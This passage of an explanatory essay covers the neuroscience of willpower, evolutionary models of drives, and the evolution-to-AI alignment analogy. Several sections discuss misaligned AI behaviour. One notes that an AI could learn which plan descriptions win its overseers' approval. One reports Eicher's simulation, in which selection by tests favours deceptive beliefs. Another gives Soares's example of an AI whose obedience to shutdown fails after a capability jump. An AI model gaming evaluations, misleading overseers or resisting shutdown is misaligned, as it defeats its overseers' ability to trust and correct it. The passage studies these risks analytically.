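Magnetic pulses can briefly disrupt a region near the surface of the brain, so researchers can use them to test whether that region contributes to patience. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) disrupted the left or right lateral prefrontal cortex in some participants and gave others fake stimulation. Participants then answered questions like this one from Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*: would you prefer $20 today or $30 in two weeks?

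Disrupting the left lateral prefrontal cortex made people choose the immediate payment more often. Disrupting the right side had no such effect, and neither did disrupting the left side when both payments were in the future. This is better evidence than a brain scan would be that the left side helps people resist an immediate reward.

But when people judged the value of the rewards, their judgments stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that the region works by changing how much an option seems to be worth. The region might act later, by helping a person choose what they already think is better. On the other hand, judging a reward may not require self-control the way giving one up does, so the value signal might change only during a real choice.

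The experiment shows that patience depends on part of the cortex, which both sides would expect. The lateral prefrontal cortex could be essential for acting on a long-term plan without being the source of the wish to carry it out.

A later scanning study, *Intertemporal decision making involves prefrontal control mechanisms*, fits this interpretation. Activity in the DLPFC rose as choices became harder, mainly in patient people, and was highest when they chose the delayed reward in the hardest cases. If the DLPFC simply produced the desire for delayed rewards, there would be no obvious reason for it to be less active when the choice was easy.

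### What self-control costs

Willpower often feels like something that runs out. For years, many psychologists explained this by saying that willpower uses up a limited resource, possibly glucose in the brain. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander once reviewed a book that tentatively supported the glucose theory. In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021), he says that the theory's key results have since failed to replicate.

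Kool and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people could keep controlling themselves but decide it isn't worth the effort. They tested this on 50 Princeton students. In one task, the students repeatedly chose between two patterned targets, each of which revealed a number. They had to say whether a number in one colour was odd or even, and whether a number in the other colour was more or less than five. With one target, the number's colour changed 90% of the time, which forced them to keep switching rules. With the other, it changed only 10% of the time. Nobody told the students about the difference, but on average they came to prefer the easier target.

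The students who avoided the harder target most also tended to report less self-control in everyday life (correlation −0.38) and to be less willing to wait for a larger gift card (−0.49). Avoidance of mental effort therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in patience. This is a strong relationship for a study of this kind, though a general lack of interest in the experiment could have produced some of it.

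The expected-value-of-control theory, which Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2013, turns this idea into a calculation. Before concentrating on something, the brain estimates how likely each amount of effort is to succeed, multiplies this by the value of success and subtracts the cost of the effort. It then picks the amount with the highest result.

| Effort | Chance of passing | Expected benefit | Cost of effort | Net value |
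|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Moderate | 60% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum | 70% | 7 | 5 | 2 |

She should make a moderate effort. If passing were worth 40 points, maximum effort would be slightly better, with a net value of 23 against 22. If the examiner decided who passed by tossing a coin, she should make no effort.

Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested both predictions and found that people put in more mental effort when the reward for success was larger and when their effort had more influence on whether they got it.

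*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, an article on habits, recommends the theory as an explanation that doesn't need a "homunculus", a little person inside the head who decides when to be strong. According to the theory, people exercise self-control for the same reason they do other things, because it seems worth doing. But the theory takes the value of success as given. The calculation would be the same whether the exam was worth 10 points because the student wants her father's approval or because of some motive that belongs to reason alone.

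The theory assigns this calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the region described in the neural integration post as detecting conflicts between motives and plans, but neuroscientists disagree about where the brain does it. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that there is still no consensus on what this region does. Some experiments suggest that it controls behaviour and others that it tracks surprises, and they try to explain both with their own model. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes some of the evidence against a control theory, questioning an experiment that had seemed to favour learning instead.

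### What brain injuries add

People with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex become more likely to choose immediate rewards. This is hard to reconcile with McClure's two systems, because losing part of an impatient system should make people more patient. It makes sense if the region helps people value every option, including delayed ones. Damage to other parts of the prefrontal cortex often has a similar effect and makes it harder to plan. However, strokes and accidents rarely damage only one region, so these cases can't show exactly which region these abilities depend on.

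The neural integration post also relies on patients who reason well but make disastrous choices. A well-known explanation for such cases is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that experience attaches bodily feelings to options. A risky investment, for example, makes a person uneasy before they have thought it through. A patient who no longer gets these feelings may be able to list an investment's pros and cons but have trouble acting on the list. If this is right, taking away someone's feelings won't leave them with a purely rational mind that pursues its own goals.

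*Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, a review, reports that injuries to the anterior cingulate cortex impair animals' decisions about whether a reward is worth the effort, and are associated with apathy in people. Patients who become apathetic lose motivation but don't become freer as a result. This seems to support Byrnes, but because the anterior cingulate is part of the cortex, a defender of the older picture could say that the injury destroyed some of the reasoner's own motives.

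### Reasons and rationalisations

When people rationalise a choice, they explain it with a reason that didn't cause it. People often have to explain choices whose causes they can't observe. For example, the Princeton students came to avoid the harder target though nobody had told them that one was harder. A student who hadn't worked this out but had to explain her preference might say she liked the other pattern. Similarly, the magnetic pulses made people take immediate money more often without changing how they rated it, so their ratings would not have revealed what affected their choices.

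Noticing one's own effort seems to depend on particular parts of the brain. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink when the word may name a different colour. *Understanding cingulotomy’s therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* describes a patient with an anterior cingulate injury who, unlike healthy people, couldn't say which trials were harder. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone can have a mental process without being able to report on it.

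Byrnes gives reasons a larger role. In his account, the cortex can represent the same action in many ways, and some of these bring more reward than others. For example, a man waiting for the gym to open realises he could go home to his couch, and he starts looking for arguments for leaving. At home he couldn't drop a weight on his foot, and he wouldn't have to talk to Tony, whom he hates. He comes up with these excuses before he decides, and they could change his decision, so they aren't just justifications after the fact.

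His excuses are still a poor guide to his motives. The couch appealed to him before he thought of Tony, and that appeal started his search for excuses. Good intentions can work the same way. A man who says he exercises for his health may care more about impressing his friends, and the thought of his health may only help make the plan attractive enough to act on.

People also find it easier to disown some motives than others. Byrnes says he would happily blame his brainstem for a binge, but would be insulted to hear that it made him do something his friends admired. If other people feel the same, their impression that reason produces their noble motives is weak evidence that it does.

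### Byrnes and Alexander on willpower

Byrnes built these ideas into a theory of willpower, which Alexander later disputed. In Byrnes's account, the cortex proposes thoughts or small plans perhaps five times a second, and the brainstem rewards or rejects each one. The thought of going to the gym scores badly because it is tiring, but the thought of being healthy scores well, so "I will go to the gym and thus be healthy" may score just well enough for the person to get up.

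If it doesn't, the thought of being healthy remains attractive, so the cortex keeps searching for a plan that includes it. The person might add that he keeps his promises and will have impressive abs. According to Byrnes, the search continues because the brainstem responds positively to the idea of health, even though it feels like a struggle between a desire for health in the cortex and a desire to lie down in the brainstem.

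This explanation should work equally well in reverse, as the man waiting outside the gym shows, so Byrnes has to explain why people usually use willpower to go to the gym. He thinks a search for a way to fit in some candy soon ends because it brings up the unpleasant thought of having eaten it, while a search for a way to do something admirable tends to produce more pleasant thoughts and last longer.

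Alexander wasn't convinced by this. He finds the thought of staying in his warm bed very pleasant, while the thought of exercising mainly reminds him that he would otherwise get fat. Byrnes replied by asking why anyone in that position ever goes to the gym. If someone does go, something about going must have been more appealing, or at least less unpleasant, than staying at home. But this is nearly true by definition. Someone who believed in independent reason could agree that going was more appealing and still say that the appeal came from reason.

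Alexander's strongest objection is that stimulants make noble choices easier, while being drunk, tired, ill or stressed makes them harder. He doubts that a drunk person has simply forgotten the benefits of self-control. He suggests that base and noble motives come from different places, and that drugs strengthen or weaken the connection from one of them.

Byrnes answers that the brainstem deducts points from any plan that requires concentration, and deducts more when a person is tired. This directly lowers the score of plans to do homework or exercise. Looking for a better description of the homework also takes concentration, so a tired brain may reject that too. Stimulants reduce the deduction, while the cortex of a very drunk person may be unable to concentrate on anything.

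The Princeton experiment supports this answer, because it suggests that mental effort has a cost and that people who are more sensitive to that cost have less self-control. A 2020 paper by Westbrook and colleagues, listed in gwern.net's *‘willpower’ directory*, states in its title that dopamine promotes mental effort by shifting the balance between benefits and costs. Most stimulants increase the effect of dopamine, so if the title is right, a stimulant could help someone finish their homework without strengthening any special source of noble motives.

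Kool and colleagues interpret their own results differently, arguing that a cost of self-control makes most sense if there are two selves, because a theory with a single set of preferences has no separate act of self-control that could carry the cost. The expected-value-of-control theory seems to answer this argument, since it treats concentration as an action that has a cost. Kool and colleagues also use "two selves" loosely enough to include Hare's single value signal, provided that some distinct mechanism can override a more basic one. Byrnes can accept such a mechanism as long as it has no motives of its own.

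Alexander has a good example against an effort penalty, though he used it to criticise a different theory, in which willpower prevents people from missing better opportunities. He can play the strategy game *Civilization* for ten hours but struggles to spend five seconds putting away dishes. The game surely takes more concentration. Byrnes could reply that the game also provides frequent small successes, which would outweigh the penalty, but this makes his theory harder to test, because he could explain almost any choice by adding another reward after the fact.

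Alexander and Byrnes also disagreed about phobias. A person can know that flying is very safe and still be terrified of it, which suggests to Alexander that a lower system isn't responding to a higher one. Byrnes agrees that a separate process, probably in the amygdala, predicts mortal danger and that conscious reasoning can't control it. He thinks it evolved this way because people who could set such predictions at will could make themselves feel safe or satisfied without doing anything to protect themselves or meet their needs. People can still change these predictions slowly through experience, for example by taking many short flights to overcome a fear of flying.

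The last example is an itch during meditation. Alexander says that resisting it feels like effort, even long after he has run out of new ways to think about it. Byrnes suspects that the brainstem detects itches directly and forces the cortex to pay attention to them, so every second of not scratching is unpleasant and takes concentration. He asks us to imagine an itch where scratching makes the whole body hurt for thirty seconds, after which the itch returns. Resisting it would take the same kind of effort, even though nobody would consider avoiding pain a noble motive.

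This is a good reply, but it changes the theory. If effort can come from holding attention in place, finding a better description of a plan is only one part of willpower, and there may be others. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that most philosophers use "willpower" to mean resolve, such as a smoker's determination to stay off cigarettes for good. None of the laboratory tasks described here measures resolve that lasts for years.

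Hare's experiment may come closest to testing the dispute, and its results partly support each side. Health and taste contributed to one value signal, as Byrnes would expect. But health counted only in people who successfully engaged the DLPFC, which fits Alexander's proposal of a connection that varies in strength. None of the experiments showed the brainstem scoring a plan, and Byrnes is not certain that it does. When a reader asked why the brainstem did the scoring and not the basal ganglia, he gave his reasons but reserved the right to change his mind.

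### Willpower without a handover

The evidence for a single value signal is better than the evidence for two rival systems, but it doesn't show where all the value comes from. If it all comes from innate drives, as Byrnes thinks, then the older brain never gave the cortex unrestricted control, and a man who gets up on Monday and goes to the gym isn't an example of a less intelligent agent safely trusting a more intelligent one.

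The man may still be an example of a reward signal that steers a clever learner. But his cortex can influence the score, because the brainstem scores only a simplified summary of each plan and the cortex affects what goes into that summary. The same trip to the gym can pass or fail depending on how he thinks about it. An AI system that learned which descriptions of its plans earned approval would have a similar advantage over its overseers.

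Byrnes describes a limit on this advantage, which is that an attractive thought becomes less attractive when a person repeatedly uses it to justify unpleasant tasks. "I keep my promises" might get someone through a few dull chores, but not 500. One of his readers noticed that a favourite song made studying easier for a while, until the song became as unpleasant as the work. The brain's evaluator learns from experience that a description was too favourable. This protects a person against repeated small exaggerations, but it would come too late if a single misleading plan did permanent damage.

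## Theory and simulations of why evolution installs drives instead of the goal of fitness

Suppose an ape can eat two kinds of fruit. A meal of red fruit leads on average to 0.002 more offspring than a meal of yellow fruit. But predators, weather and mates affect the number of offspring far more, and they add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the result of each meal. If the ape cared only about offspring, how many meals would it need to find out which fruit was better?

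If the ape eats n meals of each fruit, the difference between its two averages has a standard error of √(2s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. A difference of d stands out fairly clearly when it is twice the standard error, so n = 8s²/d². With these numbers, the ape needs 2 million meals of each fruit, or 4 million in total. At three meals a day, that would take more than 3,600 years.

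Now suppose the red fruit is also one standard deviation sweeter. By the same formula, the ape needs only eight meals of each to tell which is sweeter, so it can learn where to find the sweeter fruit within a week. The ape can't check that sweetness goes with having more offspring, but natural selection acts on a much bigger sample. A population of 10,000 apes eats about 11 million meals a year, and the apes that like the right taste leave more descendants.

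Individuals have few offspring, which makes it even harder to learn from the number they have. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine an individual with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. The individual tries each option once and sticks with whichever produced more, or tosses a coin if they tie. It will settle on the worse option a third of the time. A rival born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. Counting only the offspring that follow the final choice, the rival has 1.67 on average and the learner 1.56, so after about ten generations the rival's descendants outnumber the learner's two to one.

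Evolution can't install a preference for everything, because some facts change too quickly. A varied diet stays good for many generations, but the best place to find figs can change from year to year. In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, the best arrangement is therefore delegation, in which the animal inherits a taste for a varied diet and works out for itself where to find food. An earlier paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001), shows that individuals with a suitable utility function (a numerical measure of how much they value each outcome) can adapt quickly to odds they have never encountered. They can do this with a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities.

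### Drives that correct mistakes

An animal that cared about offspring and could reason about them might still benefit from enjoying food. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows why with a model of a single choice. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. It succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It has only clues to these probabilities, and it interprets every clue by the same rule, however reliable the clue is. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting is worth an extra y whether or not it succeeds. The agent therefore accepts if y + δ > 0, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

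Natural selection favours the value of y for which

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The agent should therefore be undecided exactly when the evidence, correctly interpreted, is evenly balanced. If the agent already interprets its clues correctly, the best y is zero, and caring only about descendants works strictly better than also enjoying food. If the agent makes mistakes, enjoying food can correct some of them.

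In one of their examples, the agent knows p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's only clue to it is a random number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the true value. It therefore skips too many meals, and the best correction is y = 1/3. The example also lets us calculate how often the agent succeeds and what happens if it later learns the true value of q.

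| What the agent knows about skipping a meal | Success without enjoyment of food | Success with enjoyment worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a random clue | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| The true probability | 55.6% | 50.0% |

Enjoying food gives the ignorant agent four ninths of the benefit that full knowledge would bring. But if the agent learns the truth and still enjoys food as much as before, it eats at every opportunity and does worse than when it was ignorant. Better knowledge improves its results only if the drive also weakens. This casts doubt on the idea that drives which worked well in apes will keep working as the reasoner improves.

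Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution doesn't supply the missing knowledge because doing so is much harder than adjusting a taste. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will favour it if carrots are good for the animal. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a vast number of coordinated changes.

The model also explains why some valuable activities need no drive of their own. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need an inborn pleasure in courtship. By contrast, people can hardly go more than a few seconds without blinking, presumably because our ancestors almost never had reliable information that holding off was a good idea.

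Fear of snakes is another case where reasoning has little influence. Suppose that each visit to a snake-infested swamp has a one in 1,000 chance of killing the visitor and otherwise has no noticeable effect. Eating a poisonous mushroom is twice as likely to kill, but it makes survivors ill, so they avoid that kind in future. A man who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no such warning, and if he crosses it every day, he has about an even chance of dying within two years. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that evolution should make us most afraid of dangers that we might underestimate without finding out until they kill us. This fear should also persist when we believe we have good reasons to ignore it.

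They explain temptation in a similar way. A hunter can often tell whether a particular hunt is too dangerous. He is a worse judge of whether he can safely leave a steak uneaten, because he can learn little from several good years about the chance of famine next year. If steak gave him more pleasure, he would eat when he should, but he would also go on too many dangerous hunts. The solution is to make him feel worse when he leaves a steak that is right in front of him. In one example, eating is equally beneficial on average whether or not the food is in sight, but the best total push towards eating is three times as strong when it is.

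If this is right, drives resist reasoning most strongly where our ancestors' reasoning was least reliable, so people's struggles in self-control experiments aren't necessarily a sign that something has gone wrong. But Samuelson and Swinkels support this mainly with familiar examples, such as people putting away the cashews before dinner, and other theories of self-control can explain many of these too.

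Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion in a preliminary draft. They write as if Nature chose the utility function, which is a metaphor for the long-run result of natural selection. Nature has information s, such as the value of fatty food, and the individual has information t, such as where the prey is today. If the individual knows both, the best utility function is simply the number of offspring, y. If it knows only t, then under certain assumptions the best function is

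U = y + α(x, s),

where x is the individual's action and α is a bonus or penalty that carries Nature's information. With this function, the individual acts exactly as it would if it knew everything. For example, people whose immune systems are compatible seem to smell good to each other, so they can choose a suitable mate without knowing any immunology. An individual with this function would also give up some of the offspring it expects in return for more food, although the function evolved because it maximises offspring.

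The agents in both models value reproductive success and also have drives, whereas a cat presumably has no concept of reproductive success. The models explain why drives would be worth adding to a desire for offspring, but not why animals would lack that desire. Robson and Robalino offer one partial explanation, that offspring are too few to learn from. Byrnes offers another, that the genome can't attach a reward to a learned concept that the animal may never form.

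### Happiness as a measuring device

A drive may also have to make small differences easy to notice. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005), a draft of a paper published two years later, treats happiness as a tool for comparing options. Rayo and Becker assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and that people can't distinguish between options whose expected happiness is nearly the same.

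Suppose a woman gathers between 0 and 100 pieces of fruit a day, and her happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 across this range. One route through the forest yields 50 pieces on average and another yields 52, so they differ in expected happiness by 0.02. If she can't notice differences in happiness smaller than 0.05, she can't tell which route is better.

Suppose instead that her happiness is 1 if she gathers at least 51 pieces and 0 otherwise. If each day's harvest varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5, the better route makes her happy 58% of the time and the other route 42%. The difference in average happiness is now 0.16, which she can easily notice. Rayo and Becker prove that a single step like this is the best happiness function under their assumptions.

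The threshold has to move when conditions change. If the trees are full and the two routes now yield 80 and 82 pieces, both will almost always make her happy until the threshold rises to about 81. Her own past harvests and those of her neighbours help to show what is possible, so the threshold should depend on both. This would explain why people get used to success and compare themselves with others. In the 2007 version of Rayo and Becker's paper, happiness fluctuates but keeps returning to its long-term average.

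People may not expect the happiness they get from a gain to fade. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that evolution systematically misleads people about how their choices will affect them in the future. A man who thinks a bigger house will make him permanently happier will work harder for it than one who knows he will soon be used to it.

The shape of the happiness function again depends on the agent's limitations. If the woman could notice even the smallest difference, any function that rose steadily with the amount of fruit would lead her to the same choice. An AI with precise enough measurements wouldn't need a moving threshold, and developers who copied one from people might get a system that was never satisfied with what it had achieved.

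### The best reward for a limited learner

Programmers face a similar problem when they build a system that learns from rewards. The theory of reinforcement learning describes how such a system can increase its total reward, but *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, by Singh, Lewis and Barto, points out that it leaves open where the reward comes from. In 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, proposed a framework for finding the best reward. Suppose F(r, e) is the evolutionary success of a given learner in environment e when it learns from reward r. The optimal reward is the r that gives the highest average F across the environments the learner might face, and it need not resemble F.

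A squirrel that can plan only a week ahead sees no benefit in burying nuts in October. If its reward depended only on surviving, it would eat well all autumn and starve in January. A reward for burying nuts would lead it to store food anyway. A squirrel that could plan for the whole winter would work out how many nuts it needed, and an extra reward for burying them might only make it bury too many.

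This suggests that the best reward gets closer to the true objective as the learner becomes less limited. If a learner always finds the plan with the highest true score, no other reward can improve on the true objective. But the best reward needn't get steadily closer to it. Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which selection favours a corrective drive only in the situation where the agent has relatively better information. Developers therefore can't assume that each improvement in an AI system makes a simpler reward safer.

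Some of these rewards look like appetites and others like curiosity. Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that reward signals lie on a continuum, with no sharp boundary between doing something for its own sake and doing it for an external reward.

Ackley and Littman (1991) let rewards evolve in a simulation almost twenty years before the 2010 framework. Their simulated creatures inherited a way of evaluating their situation and used it to learn how to act. *Learning and evolution*, a later review, explains why this is useful. An animal's senses give it a great deal of information about the world but only very indirect information about how well it is doing, and evolution may be able to turn that information into rewards the animal can learn from. Ackley and Littman describe one population's success and "ultimate demise", so an evolved evaluation didn't guarantee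 survival even in a small artificial world.

### A drive in a virtual Petri dish

The preprint *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) proposes adding a drive to a modern AI system, in the form of a component that decides whether the system should continue what it is doing, stop or do something else. A language model would then work out how to act on that decision. Shkolnikov calls the component the "id" and the language model the "ego", after Freud, but makes no claim about psychoanalysis.

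His experiment tests only a very simple version of the id. A simulated bacterium moves around a dish under the control of a program with up to twenty adjustable numbers, far too few for general reasoning. Each controller runs the body until its internal clock runs out, and the clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a controller still alive in the population takes over the body. The controllers never receive a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that keep the body near it last longer and leave more copies.

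Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds. He measured the share of time the bodies spent near food over the last twenty lifetimes.

In World 1, a separate guidance system already pushed the body towards the food. Shkolnikov expected selection to produce controllers that steered with their sensors, but the controllers instead evolved a nearly constant backward push, which kept the body moving too slowly to turn and left it just inside the feeding area. A constant push that used no sensors worked equally well. A steering program that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better, but the backward push was easier for selection to reach.

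The controllers met the standard used to select them by staying near food, though not in the way Shkolnikov had expected. This may be the paper's most useful result for AI developers, because a system can earn a high score in a way that reveals little about what it has learned.

In World 2, he made the guidance system unreliable, so a constant push no longer worked well. The controllers spent 3.4% of the time near food at the start but came to use their food sensors. By the end of every run, they spent more time near food than either the best constant push (40.5%) or his handwritten program (67.4%). In World 3, he changed something halfway through. In one version, he moved the food to a different source and compared populations that could keep evolving with frozen ones.

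| Condition | Time near food in the three runs |
|---|---|
| World 2, after selection | 68.4%, 74.0%, 85.6% |
| World 3, food moved, still evolving | 80.2%, 54.0%, 71.5% |
| World 3, food moved, frozen | 43.3%, 17.3%, 19.8% |

In the other version, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food signals. Frozen populations then steered away from food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, while populations whose mutation size could itself evolve recovered in all three runs. Recovery was much less reliable when he fixed the mutation size. Populations never recovered at one setting and recovered in two of three runs at another.

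Lineages in the same run share a world and its random events, so Shkolnikov treats the sample size as three. The experiment shows that such a population can acquire useful behaviour and later replace it, but not how often this would happen in other worlds.

The experiment also shows little about how a drive could control a reasoner, because it didn't include one. Shkolnikov proposed the connection between the id and a language model but did not test it. The controller in the dish may not even count as a drive. Hunger makes some outcomes rewarding, and a separate learning process finds ways to reach them. The controller only turns sensor readings into movement, which is closer to a reflex.

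Shkolnikov doesn't claim his design would be safe. The population was able to replace a useless response to its sensors, and the same ability might let a larger system replace a rule that protected people, if breaking the rule helped the system persist. He therefore wants to keep permissions and hard limits outside the part that adapts.

### Selection by tests

Developers select AI models partly by testing them, which might favour models that only seem aligned. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world and a separate effect on the model's test score. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value.

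When one of three clusters of beliefs was mostly deceptive and supplied a tenth of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. Selection probably didn't cause all of this increase. Eicher counted as deceptive every belief that raised the score and had a negative value, and the "neutral" cluster would have contained some of these from the start.

When models could mutate, stronger selection pushed their test scores close to the maximum while their true value fell slightly. Improving the evaluators' ability to recognise valuable beliefs reduced deception but lowered test scores. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when done on its own. Only a combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation reduced deception and increased true value without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't test these measures in pairs, so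 it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

The results show that selection can favour misleading behaviour even in simulated models that have no intention to deceive. Because these models are also unaware of being tested, the results can't show what a model would do if it understood the test.

### When the reasoner outgrows its drives

A far more capable AI might not need some of the drives that animals need. A million copies that shared their results could learn which fruit was better after four meals each, whereas the ape would need thousands of years. The AI might also predict the answer from chemistry without eating anything. This seems to be a reason to give a capable AI its designers' real goal instead of proxies.

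But evolution had an advantage over AI developers because some animals left more descendants than others whether or not anyone could define fitness. Developers have no equally reliable measure of whether an AI is doing what they want, so they may have to use proxies even if the AI itself has little need of them. Sharing experience among copies of an AI also doesn't help with dangers like the swamp if the first clear sign of a mistake is a disaster. There may be a case for giving an AI a fixed aversion to such risks that its own reasoning can't override, although it would then also avoid some situations that are safe.

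A more capable reasoner could also treat its drives as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a pregnant woman who suddenly dislikes a food should take the aversion seriously, because it may have evolved to protect the fetus. But a man with plenty of food can ignore an urge to put on twenty pounds before winter. Both can use what they know about evolution to pursue their own health because they already care about it. Learning that a drive evolved to increase the number of one's descendants doesn't make people want more descendants, as the use of contraception shows. Similarly, an AI could understand why its designers gave it a reward without sharing their purpose.

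The economic models can't predict what such an AI would do instead. Their agents choose among meals, mates or routes through a forest, and can't alter their own rewards or influence their designers. The models also describe the drives that selection would favour after acting for a long time on agents of a given ability, whereas an AI's abilities might grow a great deal after its developers chose its rewards. In the meal example, the agent that learned too much for its drive succeeded only slightly less often than before, because the worst it could do was eat too often.

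## Whether human behaviour shows evolved goals failing or holding

A couple who understand natural selection know that using a condom will probably cost them descendants, and they use one anyway. Many people who worry about AI think this is the most telling fact about the human mind. Humans are the only general reasoners that selection has produced, they point out, and once humans learned what selection favours, they went on caring about other things. The argument has four premises:

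1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Our ancestors couldn't understand fitness, but they had drives, such as hunger, lust and love of their children, that usually led to the same behaviour.
3. Modern people can understand fitness, and hardly any of them have made it their goal.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection, because both keep whatever does well by some criterion.

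The conclusion is that an AI may not adopt the goal its developers trained it on, even after it becomes clever enough to understand that goal.

Critics have attacked every premise except the second. They often talk past one another, because some ask whether natural selection has a goal at all, some whether people live up to it, and some whether training an AI is anything like selection. Someone could answer yes to one and no to another.

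### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicts that some AI system will become able to master subjects far outside its training, much as people reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and doesn't expect the system's good behaviour to survive it. He draws a parallel with people, who used their new powers of reasoning to invent condoms and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation of reproductive fitness.

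Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky on why abilities should carry over to new situations better than goals do. Yudkowsky's explanation is that experience corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals. A man who wrongly thinks a river is shallow finds out when he wades in, but no fact will correct a man who would rather collect stamps than have children. Soares likewise thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers.

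Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to leave a video game whenever a particular character tells it to. The AI always obeys, so the company concludes that it will let people shut it down. Soares expects the AI's habits of clear thinking to survive the left turn and its obedience to fail, because a system that plans well will see that it can't achieve much once it is switched off.

An AI that answered moral questions well wouldn't reassure him either. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a much cleverer chimp would be more likely than a much cleverer squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for fitness. This makes his prediction hard to test in advance, which he admits is inconvenient. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

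Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book uses evolution to warn that developers who keep selecting friendly answers may not end up with a friendly AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that AI systems will have bizarre preferences no matter how people train them. As an example, it says that a taste for sugar, which evolved before ice cream existed, led people to love ice cream. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that this barely justifies the claim. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* suggests that the comparison may obscure more than it explains. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally about examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book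 doesn't fully explain.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also criticises one of the book's central arguments. His approach to safety relies on controlling what an AI can do as well as what it wants. If that worked, an AI with somewhat strange goals might still be safe to use.

### What people do about children

Both sides can cite facts about human reproduction. More than eight billion people are alive, over ten thousand times the number of chimpanzees. But the United Nations estimates that women now have a little over two children each on average, down from about five in the 1960s. In more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady, and in South Korea it is below one. Hundreds of millions of women use modern contraception. The world's population is still growing, partly because past growth left so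 many people of childbearing age, and in 2024 the UN projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Low birth rates don't mean people have stopped wanting children. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. Women in many countries also have fewer children than they would like.

Still, wanting two or three children is very different from wanting as many descendants as possible. The difference is clearest in sperm donation, which can give a man dozens or even hundreds of children for other people to raise. One commenter estimates that a typical man who could donate but doesn't would increase his fitness by more than 10,000% if he did, while giving up almost nothing.

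*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is a written debate between Jacob Cannell, who wrote the post claiming that evolution had solved alignment, and TechneMarke. Cannell points out that some men go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, and that a few have committed serious crimes to do it. TechneMarke accepts these examples but thinks they are very rare. Cannell also mentions Elon Musk, who has many children. TechneMarke asks how many he could have if he tried to donate as much sperm as possible.

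Soares uses thought experiments to test what motivates people. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Few people would accept, and those who refused wouldn't be doing so because they expected to have fewer grandchildren. Or suppose your children could move their minds into computers and leave their DNA behind. You would probably still love them, even though loving them would no longer help spread your genes.

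A commenter who mostly agrees with Soares says that evolutionary psychologists reached a similar view in the late 1980s. For convenience, biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness. Evolutionary psychologists replaced this with the idea that animals have many specific adaptations for dealing with food, mates, territory and kin.

Contraception may be less of a break with the past than it seems. Kaj Sotala, one of the critics Byrnes's review responds to, notes that long before condoms, people could limit their families through infanticide or neglect. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden, while farmers tend to have large ones because children can work. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to foragers' habits. If that is right, modern couples are responding to their circumstances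 much as their ancestors did.

The main reply is that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception. A wowho kills or abandons a newborn has already gone through a dangerous pregnancy that used a great deal of energy. Contraception avoids this, so it could change behaviour far more than infanticide did. Even so, people may always have weighed children against other things they wanted, and cheap contraception may have led them to choose those other things much more often.

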